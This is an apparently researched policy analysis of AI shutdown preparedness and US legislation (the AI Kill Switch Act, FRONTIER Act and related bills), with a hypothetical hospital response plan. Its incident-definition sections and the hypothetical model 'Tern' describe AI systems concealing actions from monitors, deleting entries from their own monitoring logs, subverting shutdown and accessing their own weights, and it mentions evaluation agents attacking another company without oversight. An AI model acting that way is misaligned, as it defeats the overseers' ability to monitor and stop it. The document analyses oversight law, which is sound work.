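Customers already experience short interruptions. An outage on July 21, 2026 lasted 48 minutes from first notice to resolution, according to Anthropic's *Elevated errors across Fable 5* (2026), and affected the Claude app, the API and the company's coding and office agents. Pulsetic's *Claude Status · History · Incident #6633* (2026) lists an outage of 3 hours and 24 minutes on August 24, and its *Elevated errors for multiple models* (2026) lists one of almost three hours on September 3. Enterprise DNA, a business newsletter, counted the August outage as the 28th disruption in 30 days. That count probably includes many small faults, but it suggests that any serious customer already has some plan for an outage of a few hours.

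Waiting may be enough of a plan for an outage that lasts an afternoon, but Fable was unavailable for nineteen days, and nobody could say in advance how long it would be. The State of AI's *The Amazon phone call that switched off Fable 5* (2026) reports that running sessions failed and that new requests fell back to the older Opus 4.8. Not everyone got the fallback, since Willison's script received an error.

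Even an automatic fallback can fail when everyone needs it at once. At 10:03 p.m. Eastern, four minutes after Willison lost access to Fable, Anthropic reported elevated errors on Opus 4.8, according to IsDown (2026). Displaced users may have overloaded it, but nobody has published the cause, and Opus 4.8 had also had errors earlier that week, so the timing could be a coincidence. A customer whose only backup is another model from the same developer still takes an avoidable risk, because one outage or order may affect both models.

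The research firm Gartner advised customers not to rely on Anthropic's automatic fallback. It told them to rank affected work by importance, autonomy, reversibility and dependence on the particular model, and to pause anything that could not tolerate a substitute that was weaker or behaved differently. This seems better than the common advice to keep a second provider, which is sound but incomplete because a second model may follow the same instructions differently, call a tool in the wrong format or refuse requests that the first one accepted.

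The Pentagon's removal of Claude is the best-documented case of a large organisation changing models under orders. Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?* explains that swapping the model on a classified network takes minutes, but retraining the people who rely on it takes much longer. Defense One (2026) reported that the military would also have to validate the replacements again. According to MeriTalk, by June the department was about two-thirds of the way through its move to other providers, which was due by September 29. The department's technology chief described the disruption as minimal. That is encouraging, but the department had months to prepare, and an emergency order might allow only hours.

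### A hospital on a Friday evening

In a hypothetical example, a hospital uses Tern to draft discharge letters, sort patient messages by urgency, and run an agent that transfers medication records to a new system overnight. At 5 p.m. on a Friday, Harrow receives an order to shut Tern down everywhere. It closes its gateway and asks both cloud companies to do the same. At 7:40 p.m. the hospital's requests start to fail, and its staff learn about the order from the news.

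| Job | What happens at 7:40 | Prepared response |
|---|---|---|
| Discharge letters | No new drafts appear | Doctors write from a template, or use another model that the hospital has already tested |
| Patient messages | Messages arrive unsorted | The software alerts a nurse, who reads every message |
| Medication records | The agent stops with 250 of 400 records transferred | Staff freeze the transfer, cancel the agent's password and check the 250 records against the originals |

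Delayed letters are a nuisance, but a delay in handling the messages could hurt someone, especially if the software leaves a message in the ordinary queue when a request fails. A patient reporting chest pain might then wait until Monday. Switching automatically to a weaker model is also risky unless the hospital has tested that model on the same kind of message. The medication records are the hardest to repair because a half-finished transfer can look finished, and nurses may already be using the records.

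After the June suspension, Nadia Kadhim warned in CX Today's *Anthropic's Mythos-Class Fable Shutdown Raises Questions About Sovereignty and AI Continuity* of possible far-reaching consequences for hospitals, energy providers and banks. She did not report any harm to patients. A power company would face similar choices if its software used a model to sort fault reports or plan repairs.

The hospital can easily rehearse a shutdown by disabling its own access key, which would affect its software in much the same way. It could do this for an hour on a quiet afternoon, with extra nurses on duty, and check whether the alerts arrive. An hour is too short to test whether the hospital has enough staff to sort messages by hand for nineteen days, so it would need to plan those shifts separately.

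Whoever writes the order could also help by letting critical users stay connected briefly. *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (Barrett, Newman and colleagues, 2025) quotes the voluntary risk framework of NIST, the US standards institute, which recommends that deployment "cease in a safe manner" when an AI system poses unacceptable risks. Harrow's account controls would let it keep a list of hospitals connected for another two hours, at a low rate limit, while it cut off everyone else. However, an attacker who had stolen a hospital's key would also get those two hours. That risk may be acceptable if the concern is a flaw in the safeguards, but unacceptable if agents are already attacking a power grid.

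Restarting a model takes as much care as stopping it. Harrow would load the weights onto a few servers, test them and admit a small share of customers before reopening everywhere, because thousands of programs sending three weeks of saved work at once could overwhelm the service. The model may also behave differently after a restart. Fable returned with a classifier that blocked more harmless coding requests, so software that worked on June 12 might not have worked on July 1. Perez found that none of forty AI governance instruments fully specifies how to coordinate a stop, what to preserve, or when operation may resume.

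The hospital can restart letter-writing first, since a doctor reads each letter before it goes out. Automated message sorting should run alongside the nurses' own sorting for a few days, until they trust it again. The medication agent comes last, with a new password and a fresh list of records, because its old instructions describe patients who may have gone home weeks earlier.

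## What would the AI Kill Switch Act require?

Harrow's Friday-evening order would need legal authority. The AI Kill Switch Act (H.R. 9917) would require the largest AI companies to maintain working controls for stopping their models, and would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order them to use those controls after certain incidents. The Secretary would act through the director of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the department's agency for protecting federal networks and critical infrastructure.

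Lieu (2026), in *AI is already too powerful*, argued that the June action against Anthropic shows why Congress should write such a law. The government had to improvise with a trade tool that defined no risk thresholds and offered no option between inaction and a worldwide shutdown. Lieu's office posted a version of the bill dated July 13, 2026, and the U.S. House recorded its introduction on July 23.

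### Which companies and models the bill covers

The July 13 U.S. House text defines a "covered technology" as an AI system developed with more than $100 million worth of computing power, valued at the prevailing U.S. price of cloud computing. The Secretary determines that price, so a developer that owns its chips or rents them at a discount cannot use its own lower costs instead.

The duties fall on a "covered entity", which is a company that operates such a system, or a product that includes one, and offers it to others through an API, a hosted service or similar means. The company and its affiliates must also have earned at least $500 million in gross revenue from the technology in the previous calendar year.

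The revenue test works with a delay. Suppose Harrow earns $450 million from Tern in 2027 and $2 billion in 2028. The company would have no duties under the bill until January 2029, even though Tern might be one of the world's most widely used models for most of 2028.

It is also unclear how to count revenue "from such technology" when the model is only one part of a product. An advertising company might use a large model to choose which advertisements people see, and the bill gives no method for deciding how much of the company's income comes from the model. Nikki Bhargava, a partner at the law firm Reed Smith, reads the bill fairly narrowly in TechTarget's *AI Kill Switch Act raises questions for CIOs*. Bhargava thinks it targets frontier developers and the companies that build the first layer of systems on their models, and that few companies will reach $500 million. On this reading, a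 business that only buys software with ChatGPT inside would not be covered.

The Act might cover cloud companies. Harrow's partner in Oregon operates Tern and sells access to it, so the partner would have its own duties if it earned at least $500 million from those sales. If it earned less, an order would bind only Harrow.

The bill exempts anyone who operates or supplies a covered system only for personal, academic or non-commercial use. Hardly any of them earn $500 million from a model, so the exemption does little at first. It could matter later, because the Secretary must rewrite the definitions of "covered entity" and "covered technology" within 90 days of enactment and again every year. The exemption limits whom those new definitions can cover.

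The text sets no upper or lower bound for the new definitions, so a Secretary could move either the $100 million or the $500 million figure a long way without returning to Congress. The Secretary must consider the burden on small businesses, the need to cover work that could advance AI capabilities relevant to national security, and how developers deploy their models and make the weights available. Roll Call's *AI companies would need 'kill switch' under new bipartisan bill* reported that CISA would also set rules on which security incidents count, but the July 13 text grants no power to rewrite the definition of an incident.

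### What $100 million of computing buys

Some AI laws set their thresholds by the number of arithmetic operations used in training, such as 10²⁶ in California's. Dividing the bill's $100 million figure by the hourly price of running one chip gives the number of chip-hours that money would buy. Multiplying that by 3,600 and by the chip's operations per second gives a total that can be compared with those thresholds.

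Nvidia's H100 is the usual reference chip. On August 11, 2026, the price tracker GetDeploying put its median on-demand rental price at $3.38 an hour, across 285 listings from 48 providers. When Meta trained its largest Llama 3 model on about 16,000 H100s, each performed roughly 380 to 430 trillion useful operations a second, so 400 trillion is a reasonable middle value.

At $3.38 per chip-hour, $100 million pays for about 29.6 million chip-hours, or 16,000 chips running for 77 days. If each chip performs 400 trillion operations per second, that comes to about 4.3 × 10²⁵ operations. Reaching California's threshold of 10²⁶ operations would cost about $235 million, so at this price the bill would cover models trained with less than half that much computing.

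The result depends heavily on which price the Secretary picks:

| Price per H100-hour | Where the price comes from | Operations for $100 million | Cost of 10²⁶ operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1.49 | Low end of marketplaces and specialist clouds | 9.7 × 10²⁵ | $103 million |
| $3.00 | Median, August 2025 | 4.8 × 10²⁵ | $208 million |
| $3.38 | Median, August 2026 | 4.3 × 10²⁵ | $235 million |
| $7.50 | Roughly Amazon's price | 1.9 × 10²⁵ | $521 million |
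| $12.29 | High end of the largest clouds | 1.2 × 10²⁵ | $853 million |

At the highest price, the Act would cover models trained with about an eighth of the computing required at the lowest price. "Prevailing market price" could plausibly mean the median listed price or the price a developer pays to reserve thousands of chips for months, which is probably much lower than the on-demand rate.

Chip speed matters less, provided the numerical precision stays the same. Across Meta's range of 380 to 430 trillion operations per second, the result varies only from 4.0 to 4.6 × 10²⁵. But the H100 can work about twice as fast with less precise numbers, so a developer that trained this way could perform nearly twice as many operations for the same money.

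The Secretary could avoid the conversion by counting chip-hours and pricing them. Even then, because the test uses the prevailing price, a model developed with $120 million of computing would drop below the threshold if prices fell by 20 percent, with no change in what the model can do. The text also covers computing used to *develop* a system, which might include failed runs and preliminary experiments as well as the final training run. Developers spend heavily on those failed runs and experiments, so including them could push a mid-sized model over the threshold.

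### The controls a company must keep

Within 90 days of enactment, the Secretary must issue rules requiring each covered company to maintain the technical ability to stop inference, end users' access, shut the technology down, and suspend access for a particular account, user or pattern of use.

The power to suspend accounts extends to users whom the company or the Secretary identifies as posing a risk of breaking the law or the company's own terms of service. In ordinary times, a company only has to maintain the ability to suspend these users, but after a covered incident the Secretary could order it to suspend them.

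The mandatory list does not include throttling, although the sponsors' announcement, the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026), describes it as a requirement. The Secretary need only *consider* requiring a graduated set of measures, including slowing inference, cutting computing power, disabling one capability, and moving dependent work to a backup or an earlier version of the model. When writing the rules, the Secretary must also consider whether a measure could disrupt critical infrastructure, but the text doesn't expressly require the same check before an order.

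The mandatory rules would be due 90 days after the bill became law, and CISA would have 180 days to publish voluntary standards for shutting down a model. If the bill became law on January 3, 2027, the rules would be due by April 3 and the standards by July 2. The bill does not delay the emergency power until either exists, so an order could come before companies know exactly what controls the department expects them to have.

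A company must also report a covered incident within 15 days of becoming aware of it. That allows time for an investigation but is far too slow for an emergency warning. OpenAI needed four days to trace the Hugging Face attack to its own test, and under this rule it could have waited another 15 before telling the department. The Secretary may act on information from other sources, as the Commerce Department did in June after Amazon's call.

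### What counts as an incident

The Secretary may issue an order only after determining that a covered incident "has occurred". The bill defines four kinds:

- someone or something sabotages or interferes with a lawful instruction to shut down a covered technology;
- the technology does something its developer or operator did not intend, and this causes at least 10 deaths or $100 million in economic damage;
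- the technology conceals a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism;
- a "loss-of-control scenario" occurs.

In a loss-of-control scenario, the technology pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend. The text gives four examples: disobeying instructions in critical infrastructure or another high-stakes setting, changing its own rules or safety restrictions without permission, subverting a monitoring or shutdown mechanism, and gaining unauthorised access to its own weights. These examples follow the word "including", so other cases could qualify.

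Only one of the four kinds of trigger requires actual harm. An agent caught editing the log its operators use to monitor it could lead to an order before it has caused any harm. This partly makes up for the fact that the bill gives no power to act on a prediction. Brad Carson of Americans for Responsible Innovation praised the bill for letting the government act when a deployed system poses a "credible risk" of catastrophe, but that phrase appears only in the passage on graduated controls.

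Each of the four kinds counts only if it happens "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing". The bill defines red-teaming as testing that uses adversarial methods to find a system's flaws in a controlled environment that simulates real conditions. The exclusion makes sense because developers deliberately provoke bad behaviour in tests, and they would have a reason to test less if every success counted as an emergency.

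It makes the Hugging Face attack a hard case, however, because the attack began inside an internal evaluation. Broadband Breakfast asked whether the bill would cover an incident like that. The best argument that it would is that a test is no longer a controlled environment once the agents are attacking another company over the open internet. OpenAI could answer that its evaluation was still running, and that "other structured testing", which the bill leaves undefined, does not have to be controlled. The first reading seems more sensible, but a company facing an order would argue for the second.

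The June case fits even less well, because it concerned people getting around Fable's safeguards. Nobody reported that Fable had hidden anything or pursued a goal of its own, and no deaths or large losses had occurred. On those facts, the Secretary of Homeland Security could not have used the bill on June 12. Lieu's office still says the bill addresses the problems caused by both incidents.

### From the order to the courtroom

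Suppose Tern plans maintenance for an electricity company, and the company's engineers find that Tern has been deleting entries from its own monitoring log. The Secretary must consult the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence before giving an order, but does not need their agreement. The text requires a determination that an incident has occurred, but it sets no standard of proof and does not require the Secretary to give Harrow written reasons.

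At 9 a.m. on a Monday, the Secretary orders Harrow to shut Tern down. The bill requires the action to be "proportionate to the nature and immediacy" of the incident. Lieu says the approach is to restrict first and shut down only when lesser measures would not be enough, which is stricter than the bill's text. Harrow could argue that cutting off the electricity company's account would have been enough, but the bill does not require the Secretary to try that first.

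Harrow must preserve Tern's weights and telemetry (the automatic records of how it has been running) as soon as practicable. As far as it can, it must also tell operators and users about the order and how it might affect them. Such notice would have helped the hospital whose staff learned of the shutdown from the news, although it need not arrive before service stops. Harrow must also confirm to the Secretary that it has carried out the order.

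The Secretary must then verify this through an audit, telemetry, an on-site inspection or another forensic review. The department could subpoena documents and take testimony under oath, which would help it find copies on research machines or at cloud companies. Disobeying the order could cost Harrow up to $20 million a day. The Secretary must also report to Congress on the incident and the order, but the Act sets no deadline. Nonpublic information that Harrow submits is exempt from public-records requests, so outsiders might learn little more than they did from the private letter in June.

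Harrow has until 9 a.m. on Wednesday, 48 hours after the order, to petition the Secretary who gave it to reconsider. Tern stays off while the petition is pending. The Secretary has five days to answer, and not answering counts as a refusal. If Harrow files at the last moment, it could wait until the following Monday without getting an answer.

Harrow also has 60 days to ask the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, to review the order. The bill does not appear to require a petition to the Secretary first, and it sets no deadline for the court to rule. Legion, the customer that sued in June, could not have used this route, because the bill offers it only to the company under the order. Customers would have to rely on general administrative law.

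### Gaps in the text

The bill sets no end date for an order, no conditions for lifting it, and no duty to review it after a given time. This matters most to a company that has fixed the problem. If Harrow repairs Tern on the tenth day, the 48-hour window for a petition will already have closed. Harrow can still go to court, but the court would review whether the original order was lawful, not whether the repair works. In practice Harrow would have to negotiate, as Anthropic did.

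The bill gives no express power to stop training. The required controls all concern a model that is running or the people using it. A Secretary might argue that "action proportionate" to an incident could include halting the training of a successor, but that would be a strained reading, because the actions listed in the provision all concern a working system.

The Act does not make clear whether it covers models used only inside a company. A company is covered only if it makes "such technology" available to others, but the definition of a covered technology has no such condition. On one reading, OpenAI is covered because it sells GPT models, and the Secretary could give it orders about any expensive model it has, released or not. On the other, the duties apply only to the models a company offers to others. The difference matters because, as Roll Call reported, one of the models in the Hugging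 Face attack was unreleased.

Under either reading, the bill would not cover a developer that sells no access to its models. Safe Superintelligence, a company set up to build superhuman AI, offered no model to outsiders as of August 2026, so it would not have been a covered entity however much it spent on training. This is a strange result for a bill about loss of control, since a developer can lose control of a model it has never sold access to.

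Open-weight models expose a different weakness. Someone who downloads a model and runs it privately does not offer it to others or earn $500 million from it, so the bill places no duty on that person. If the developer is a covered company, it must be able to "stop inference" of its technology, which it cannot do on other people's machines. Taken literally, this duty might prevent covered companies from publishing the weights of their largest models. The Secretary could instead write rules that apply only to the developer's own servers, and the instruction to consider how weights are made available would allow either approach. Lieu explained the urgency in terms of hosted systems when he spoke of hacks by "advanced closed-weight models" in an August CNBC interview, reposted by the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu (2026).

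The duties also don't cover most of the programs that customers run to turn a model into an agent. Such a program may be only 20 to 30 lines of code, according to law professor Thinh Nguyen in USA Today's *AI 'kill switch' could shut internet*.

### Supporters, critics and prospects

The bill's supporters include the AI Policy Network, Americans for Responsible Innovation, ControlAI, the Alliance for Secure AI and the Future of Life Institute, all of which campaign on the risks of advanced AI. Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network also argued that developers who can monitor and stop their agents will be able to sell them in higher-stakes markets. ControlAI's Connor Leahy called the bill a step in the right direction but said addressing the risk of human extinction from superintelligent AI would take more work.

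The sponsors also cite an AI Policy Institute poll in which 86 percent of voters supported requiring a guaranteed ability to shut systems down. The poll shows strong support for the duty on companies but is weaker evidence of support for the emergency power, because people may want an off switch without wanting the Department of Homeland Security to control it. Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark said in September that society might eventually want rules on kill switches, but he was discussing the general idea, not endorsing H.R. 9917.

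Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI* (2026) argues against the Act. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank that favours limited government, considers it very unlikely that officials could use the law quickly enough to stop a cyber intrusion. He also fears that companies would treat the legal minimum as sufficient and stop competing on safety. His point about speed is persuasive for attacks like the one on Hugging Face, but less so for a problem that continues for weeks. His second objection is harder to assess because companies now have no federal minimum to settle for. Bhargava expects some opposition over cost, since the required controls are not simple to build and existing systems may lack them.

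Foreign governments may object too. Shortly before the bill was introduced, Secretary of State Marco Rubio asked US diplomats to counter talk of an American "kill switch" over technology that other countries use, according to Politico's *House AI 'kill switch' bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026). The bill would write a version of that power into law without requiring the US to consult allies whose hospitals or ministries depend on the model.

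People sometimes confuse H.R. 9917 with John Kennedy's AI Emergency Button Act, a Senate bill that would require a kill switch in advanced models but leave companies to decide when to use it. On September 16, Kennedy, a Republican, asked the Senate to advance his bill by unanimous consent, which a single senator can block, and Rand Paul objected. According to News' *US Senate blocks AI 'kill switch' bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026), Paul asked whether doctors would have to build a kill switch into software that analyses prescriptions. The House bill's cost and revenue tests would exempt most such software, although the company supplying the underlying model might still have to comply.

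H.R. 9917 was still in committee in late November. Crowell & Moring lists it among many competing AI proposals in *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) and warns that divided government makes the scope and timing of any law uncertain. On December 4, the Associated Press found no clear consensus on which ideas could make it into final legislation, in *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026). President Trump, whose signature the bill would probably need, has encouraged the industry to police itself. If the bill lapses on January 3, Lieu can reintroduce it from a stronger position. House Democrats elected him caucus chair on November 18, so he will be among the leaders who set the new House's agenda.

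## What would the Commerce Department bills allow?

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) on July 23, 2026, the same day Lieu and Moran introduced the AI Kill Switch Act. Most of the bill deals with safety plans, outside audits and incident reports. Section 8 would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict a frontier model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk", even if the model has not yet harmed anyone.

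Obernolte and Scott Franklin had both signed the June letter asking the Commerce Department to justify its order against Anthropic. *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (Office of Congressman Jay Obernolte, 2026) lists both as sponsors. Section 8 would require the Secretary to answer two of that letter's questions in future cases, by explaining each order and stating what would end it.

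### Which models an order could reach

The July 22 text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, including both the original training run and later fine-tuning. At the median chip-rental price in August, that much computing cost about $235 million, more than twice the threshold in H.R. 9917.

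Section 8 has no revenue test and applies to any company that has trained a frontier model or started training one. H.R. 9917 would not cover Safe Superintelligence, because the company sells no access to its models, but Section 8 would allow an order against it once it began a large enough training run.

An order can restrict a model's deployment, internal use or development. Power over development is the biggest addition to what H.R. 9917 offers, because it would let the Secretary stop a training run. The bill expressly covers companies that have only started training, so a company halfway through its first large run could argue that it has no frontier model until the run passes 10²⁶ operations, but would probably lose. A clearer definition would prevent the dispute.

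The bill creates a new official, the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, who could raise the computing threshold but not lower it. This protects smaller developers from a gradual expansion of the law. But if training becomes more efficient, a model below the threshold could match today's frontier models and still not be covered by section 8.

### What counts as an imminent catastrophic risk

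The bill defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's work with a frontier model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The harm must come from a single incident in which the model does at least one of the following:

- gives help that is not publicly available with developing or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber weapon;
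- carries out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it;
- evades the control of its developer or user.

The bill defines an "imminent" catastrophic risk as one that is "present or impending". This is odd, because a risk can be present long before the disaster. If Tern could help someone make a dangerous virus, the risk would exist today even if nobody could finish the work for a year. Read literally, "imminent" adds almost nothing. A court would probably expect some urgency, since the bill elsewhere treats imminence as a reason to skip advance notice, but the wording would support a Secretary who wanted to act early.

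The definition of catastrophic risk closely follows California's SB 53, which uses it mainly to decide what companies must assess and report. Its boundaries matter more in a law that can take a model offline. For example, if criminals used agents to steal $200,000 from each of 10,000 businesses, the losses would total $2 billion, but the company could argue that these were 10,000 separate incidents. A supervised cyberattack might also fall outside the second category, although it could qualify under the first if the model helped build the weapon.

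The Secretary would have had a better basis for acting against Fable in June under this bill than under H.R. 9917, because section 8 does not require an incident. But the Secretary would have needed to find that Fable could foreseeably contribute to a disaster of the required size by giving help that was not publicly available. Anthropic could have answered that other public models found the same flaws. Commerce could then have pointed to a separate exclusion for public information, which applies only when the information is available from a source other than a foundation model. A central question would have been whether help from a rival AI model counts as "publicly available."

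The Hugging Face attack fits the second category more easily. It was a cyberattack by agents acting without meaningful oversight, and section 8 has no exception for testing. Commerce would still have needed to find a foreseeable risk of $1 billion in damage or more than 50 casualties. It also would not have known which company should receive the order until OpenAI traced the agents.

The definition leaves out risks from the federal government's own lawful activities. Section 8 therefore offers no way to stop the Pentagon from using a model lawfully, even if that use is dangerous.

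### From a warning to a final order

The largest developers would have to hire an independent verification organization (IVO), a licensed outside auditor that can see their unredacted records at any time, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary* from Congresswoman Lori Trahan's office. An IVO that finds an imminent catastrophic risk would have to refer it to the Secretary within 72 hours, whereas H.R. 9917 allows 15 days for reporting an incident. Only companies with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI development spending over three years would need an IVO. For smaller frontier developers, Commerce would depend on incident reports, its own testing or a tip.

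The newsletter Policy Gradients sees an advantage in letting specialists do the routine checks while Commerce intervenes only when a catastrophe threatens. That works if Commerce has people who can judge a referral quickly. *The FRONTIER Act Barely Creates Its Implementing Office* raises the concern that it may not. The July definitions call for the Secretary to appoint an Under Secretary, but section 8 only requires the Secretary to consult that official, whose advice the Secretary can overrule.

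Suppose an IVO finds that Tern can guide an amateur through making a dangerous virus. On March 1, 2027, the Secretary serves Harrow with a provisional order to stop offering the model. The Secretary needs only a preliminary determination that the risk exists. Normally, the Secretary must first give Harrow notice, a hearing and a chance to fix the problem, but may skip these steps if the danger is too urgent and the order comes with a written explanation. Harrow then promptly gets its chance to fix the problem.

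The provisional order lasts at most 45 days, until April 15. Harrow has until March 11 to request an expedited hearing, and the Secretary has 30 days from the request to hold it and decide. The Secretary may choose a hearing officer to run it. The government must show Harrow the information it relied on and prove that adequate evidence supports the order.

The deadlines put pressure on the government as well as the company. If Harrow asks for a hearing, the Secretary can issue a final order only after deciding the case and while the provisional order is still in force. If the Secretary has not decided by April 15, Tern can return, and the Secretary cannot impose another provisional order on materially the same facts. Under H.R. 9917, by contrast, an unanswered petition counts as a refusal and the model stays off.

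Suppose instead that the Secretary rejects Harrow's case and issues a final order on April 10. The order must include a written finding with the facts and main reasons behind it. If the department has published methods for judging this kind of risk, the Secretary must also apply them in a technical assessment. Section 8 does not require the department to publish any, and if it hasn't, the Secretary could issue a final order without an assessment.

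The final order lapses after 90 days, on July 9, unless the Secretary renews it. Each renewal can last up to 90 days and needs a new finding based on the facts at that time. There is no limit on the number of renewals, so Tern could stay off for years.

Courts can hear only constitutional claims against a provisional order until a final order exists. After that, the federal district court in Washington can review both orders. The judge must set a schedule within 10 days of a lawsuit, but Tern stays off unless the court decides otherwise. Fable was unavailable for 19 days, so a suspension of similar length under section 8 could begin and end before any court considered whether Commerce was right about the danger.

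### How an order ends

Every order must describe its restrictions, the time allowed for compliance, the criteria for lifting the order, and the conduct or circumstances that create the risk. It must also describe any change the company could make to remove the risk, but Commerce can issue an order even when no fix is available.

If Harrow retrained Tern's safeguards by March 11 and applied for release that day, the Secretary would have to answer within 14 days. The order must end, in whole or in part, if Harrow meets the order's stated criteria. It must also end if lifting it would no longer create an imminent catastrophic risk, even if Harrow has not met all the criteria. H.R. 9917 has neither rule.

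The Secretary could still write criteria that are vague or very hard to meet. Congress would receive a copy of each order within three days, which would give lawmakers a chance to object. Commerce would have to publish final orders, renewals and decisions to lift an order, with redactions where needed, but it would not have to publish provisional orders.

An order can apply only to particular users, purposes or ways of accessing the model, or only to versions that lack a specified safeguard, without shutting down the whole service. For example, Commerce could let hospitals keep using Tern for discharge letters while forbidding Harrow to offer it to anyone else without a new virology filter. Commerce could also issue another order based on nationality, which would raise the same problem if the company could not identify its users' citizenship.

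### Who has to obey

A section 8 order binds the developer, its affiliates and their successors, so Harrow could not avoid the order by selling Tern to a sister company. It also binds anyone who knows about the order and acts "in concert or participation" with them in the restricted activity. This should include Harrow's cloud partner in Oregon. The wording also covers the partner in Frankfurt, but an American court might struggle to enforce the order there if the German company refused to comply.

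Under the U.S. House text, the order also covers every version made by changing Tern's weights, including by fine-tuning or compressing the model or merging it with another. The Secretary can exempt these versions. The order extends as well to any model developed after it that is trained in substantial part using Tern's outputs, weights or internal workings. If Harrow were training a successor on Tern's answers, the order could cover the successor too.

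The order would not automatically cover models already trained on Tern's outputs, but the Secretary could name them in the order or add them later. H.R. 9917 has no similar rule for derived models. The order places legal duties on people and does not itself disable files, so how well the rule would work against copies held by others is a separate question.

### Closing off other routes

Section 8 would be the only way for any federal official, including the President, to restrict a frontier model on the ground that it poses an imminent catastrophic risk. An order that ignored the procedure would be unenforceable, and the developer could ask a court to block it. Commerce could not send another private export-control letter if its real reason was such a risk.

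Much would depend on proving why the government acted, because the rule applies when imminent catastrophic risk is at least a substantial part of the ground for the action. The June letter cited military-intelligence uses and emerging technologies, and next time officials could argue that they were protecting national security more generally. A vague letter could therefore be safer for the government than a candid one, since a company might need the government's internal records to show that the stated reason was incomplete.

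The rule might also reach less formal pressure, because it covers actions with the "purpose or effect" of limiting a developer. In June, OpenAI delayed GPT-5.6 after a request, without being ordered to. But a company that agreed under similar pressure might have little interest in suing, and the government could say it acted voluntarily.

The two July bills would conflict if Congress passed both unchanged. After Tern deleted entries from a monitoring log, the Homeland Security Secretary could use H.R. 9917 if the reason for acting was simply that a covered incident had occurred. But if the reason was a threatened catastrophe, section 8 would require an order from Commerce instead. Congress could avoid the conflict by adding a sentence to H.R. 9917 that expressly refers to section 8, because the FRONTIER Act recognises that kind of exception.

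Commerce would have 180 days to write rules on safety plans and auditors, but it could issue an emergency order as soon as the bill became law and the Secretary had appointed an Under Secretary to consult.

### Three later proposals

On November 19, Trahan released a summary of a revised FRONTIER Act. The main reported change is that the revision would let stronger state laws survive, whereas the July version would stop states from imposing new transparency, auditing and incident reporting duties on developers, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). Trahan had not released the full bill text by November 29.

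No change to the emergency power has been reported. Hashim and colleagues write that, under the revision, a Commerce regulator would oversee testing by independent organizations and the government could block dangerous models, but there would be no binding federal safety standards. They do not give a new trigger, time limit or start date for emergency orders. The July text is therefore still the best guide to how such an order might work, though its 45-day and 90-day limits could change. Obernolte is not a formal sponsor of the revision, so Trahan may need to change the revision further to win back Republican support.

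Senator Adam Schiff, a Democrat, introduced the MONITOR Act on December 3, according to an announcement carried by Targeted News Service. Hashim and colleagues explain that the bill would require companies to get approval before releasing an advanced model. A regulator in the Commerce Department could block the release until it approved the model, and independent organizations would do the testing. Officials would not have to wait for an incident or prove an emergency, because the requirement would apply whenever a company wanted to release such a model. Hashim and colleagues do not say when the requirement would begin, or whether the regulator could later withdraw an approval.

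The SAFE AI Act would let the Commerce Secretary block the release of a model that seems unacceptably dangerous after government evaluators have tested it. The Secretary could also halt a model in an emergency. In *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026), Representative Sara Jacobs, who is drafting the bill with Republican Celeste Maloy and Democrat Don Beyer, described this as targeted authority over models that pose "a serious and immediate danger." The statement promises due process but gives no maximum length for an order.

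If the SAFE AI Act became law on March 1, 2027, the Secretary could halt a model almost at once, but most of the new system would not start until about September 2028. Until then, the Secretary would have to judge emergencies without the bill's full testing system. That still seems better than delaying the emergency power too, since a dangerous model might cause harm before the testing system is ready.

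According to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), Democrats will hold at least 259 House seats and 56 Senate seats in the Congress that begins on January 3. Their Senate majority is short of the 60 votes that most bills need to overcome a filibuster.

### What each design gains and gives up

The table compares the emergency and blocking powers. A dash means that Hashim and colleagues do not cover the point. The revised FRONTIER Act has no separate column because its reported changes do not concern these features.

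| | AI Kill Switch Act, introduced July 23 | FRONTIER Act, introduced July 23 | MONITOR Act, introduced December 3 | SAFE AI Act, discussion draft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who orders or blocks | Homeland Security Secretary | Commerce Secretary | Regulator in Commerce | Commerce Secretary |
| Before or after harm | After an incident, which need not have caused harm | Before or after | Before release | Before release, or in an emergency |
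| Reach over training | No express power | Yes | — | Could set limits on capability growth and development inputs |
| Duration | No limit | Up to 45 days, then renewable orders of up to 90 | Until approval | — |
| Verification | Audit, telemetry, inspection or other forensic review | No set procedure | — | Evaluators work inside companies, mainly to test models |
| Duty to build shutdown controls | Yes | No | — | — |

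H.R. 9917 requires an incident before officials can act, so its trigger is relatively concrete. Officials can point to a deleted log or a disobeyed instruction instead of predicting a disaster. This makes it easier to act on early signs of lost control, such as Tern hiding its actions from an electricity company, when Commerce might struggle to show a risk of 50 deaths. But officials could not act under H.R. 9917 if tests showed that Tern could help make a virus and nobody had yet tried to make one with it.

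The FRONTIER Act could deal with that second case, and could stop Harrow from training a more capable successor. But officials would have to make a difficult prediction, and a mistake could take a useful model away from everyone for weeks without ordinary court review. The time limits reduce the harm from a mistake, although the hospital that relies on Tern would still have to manage without it for the first 45 days.

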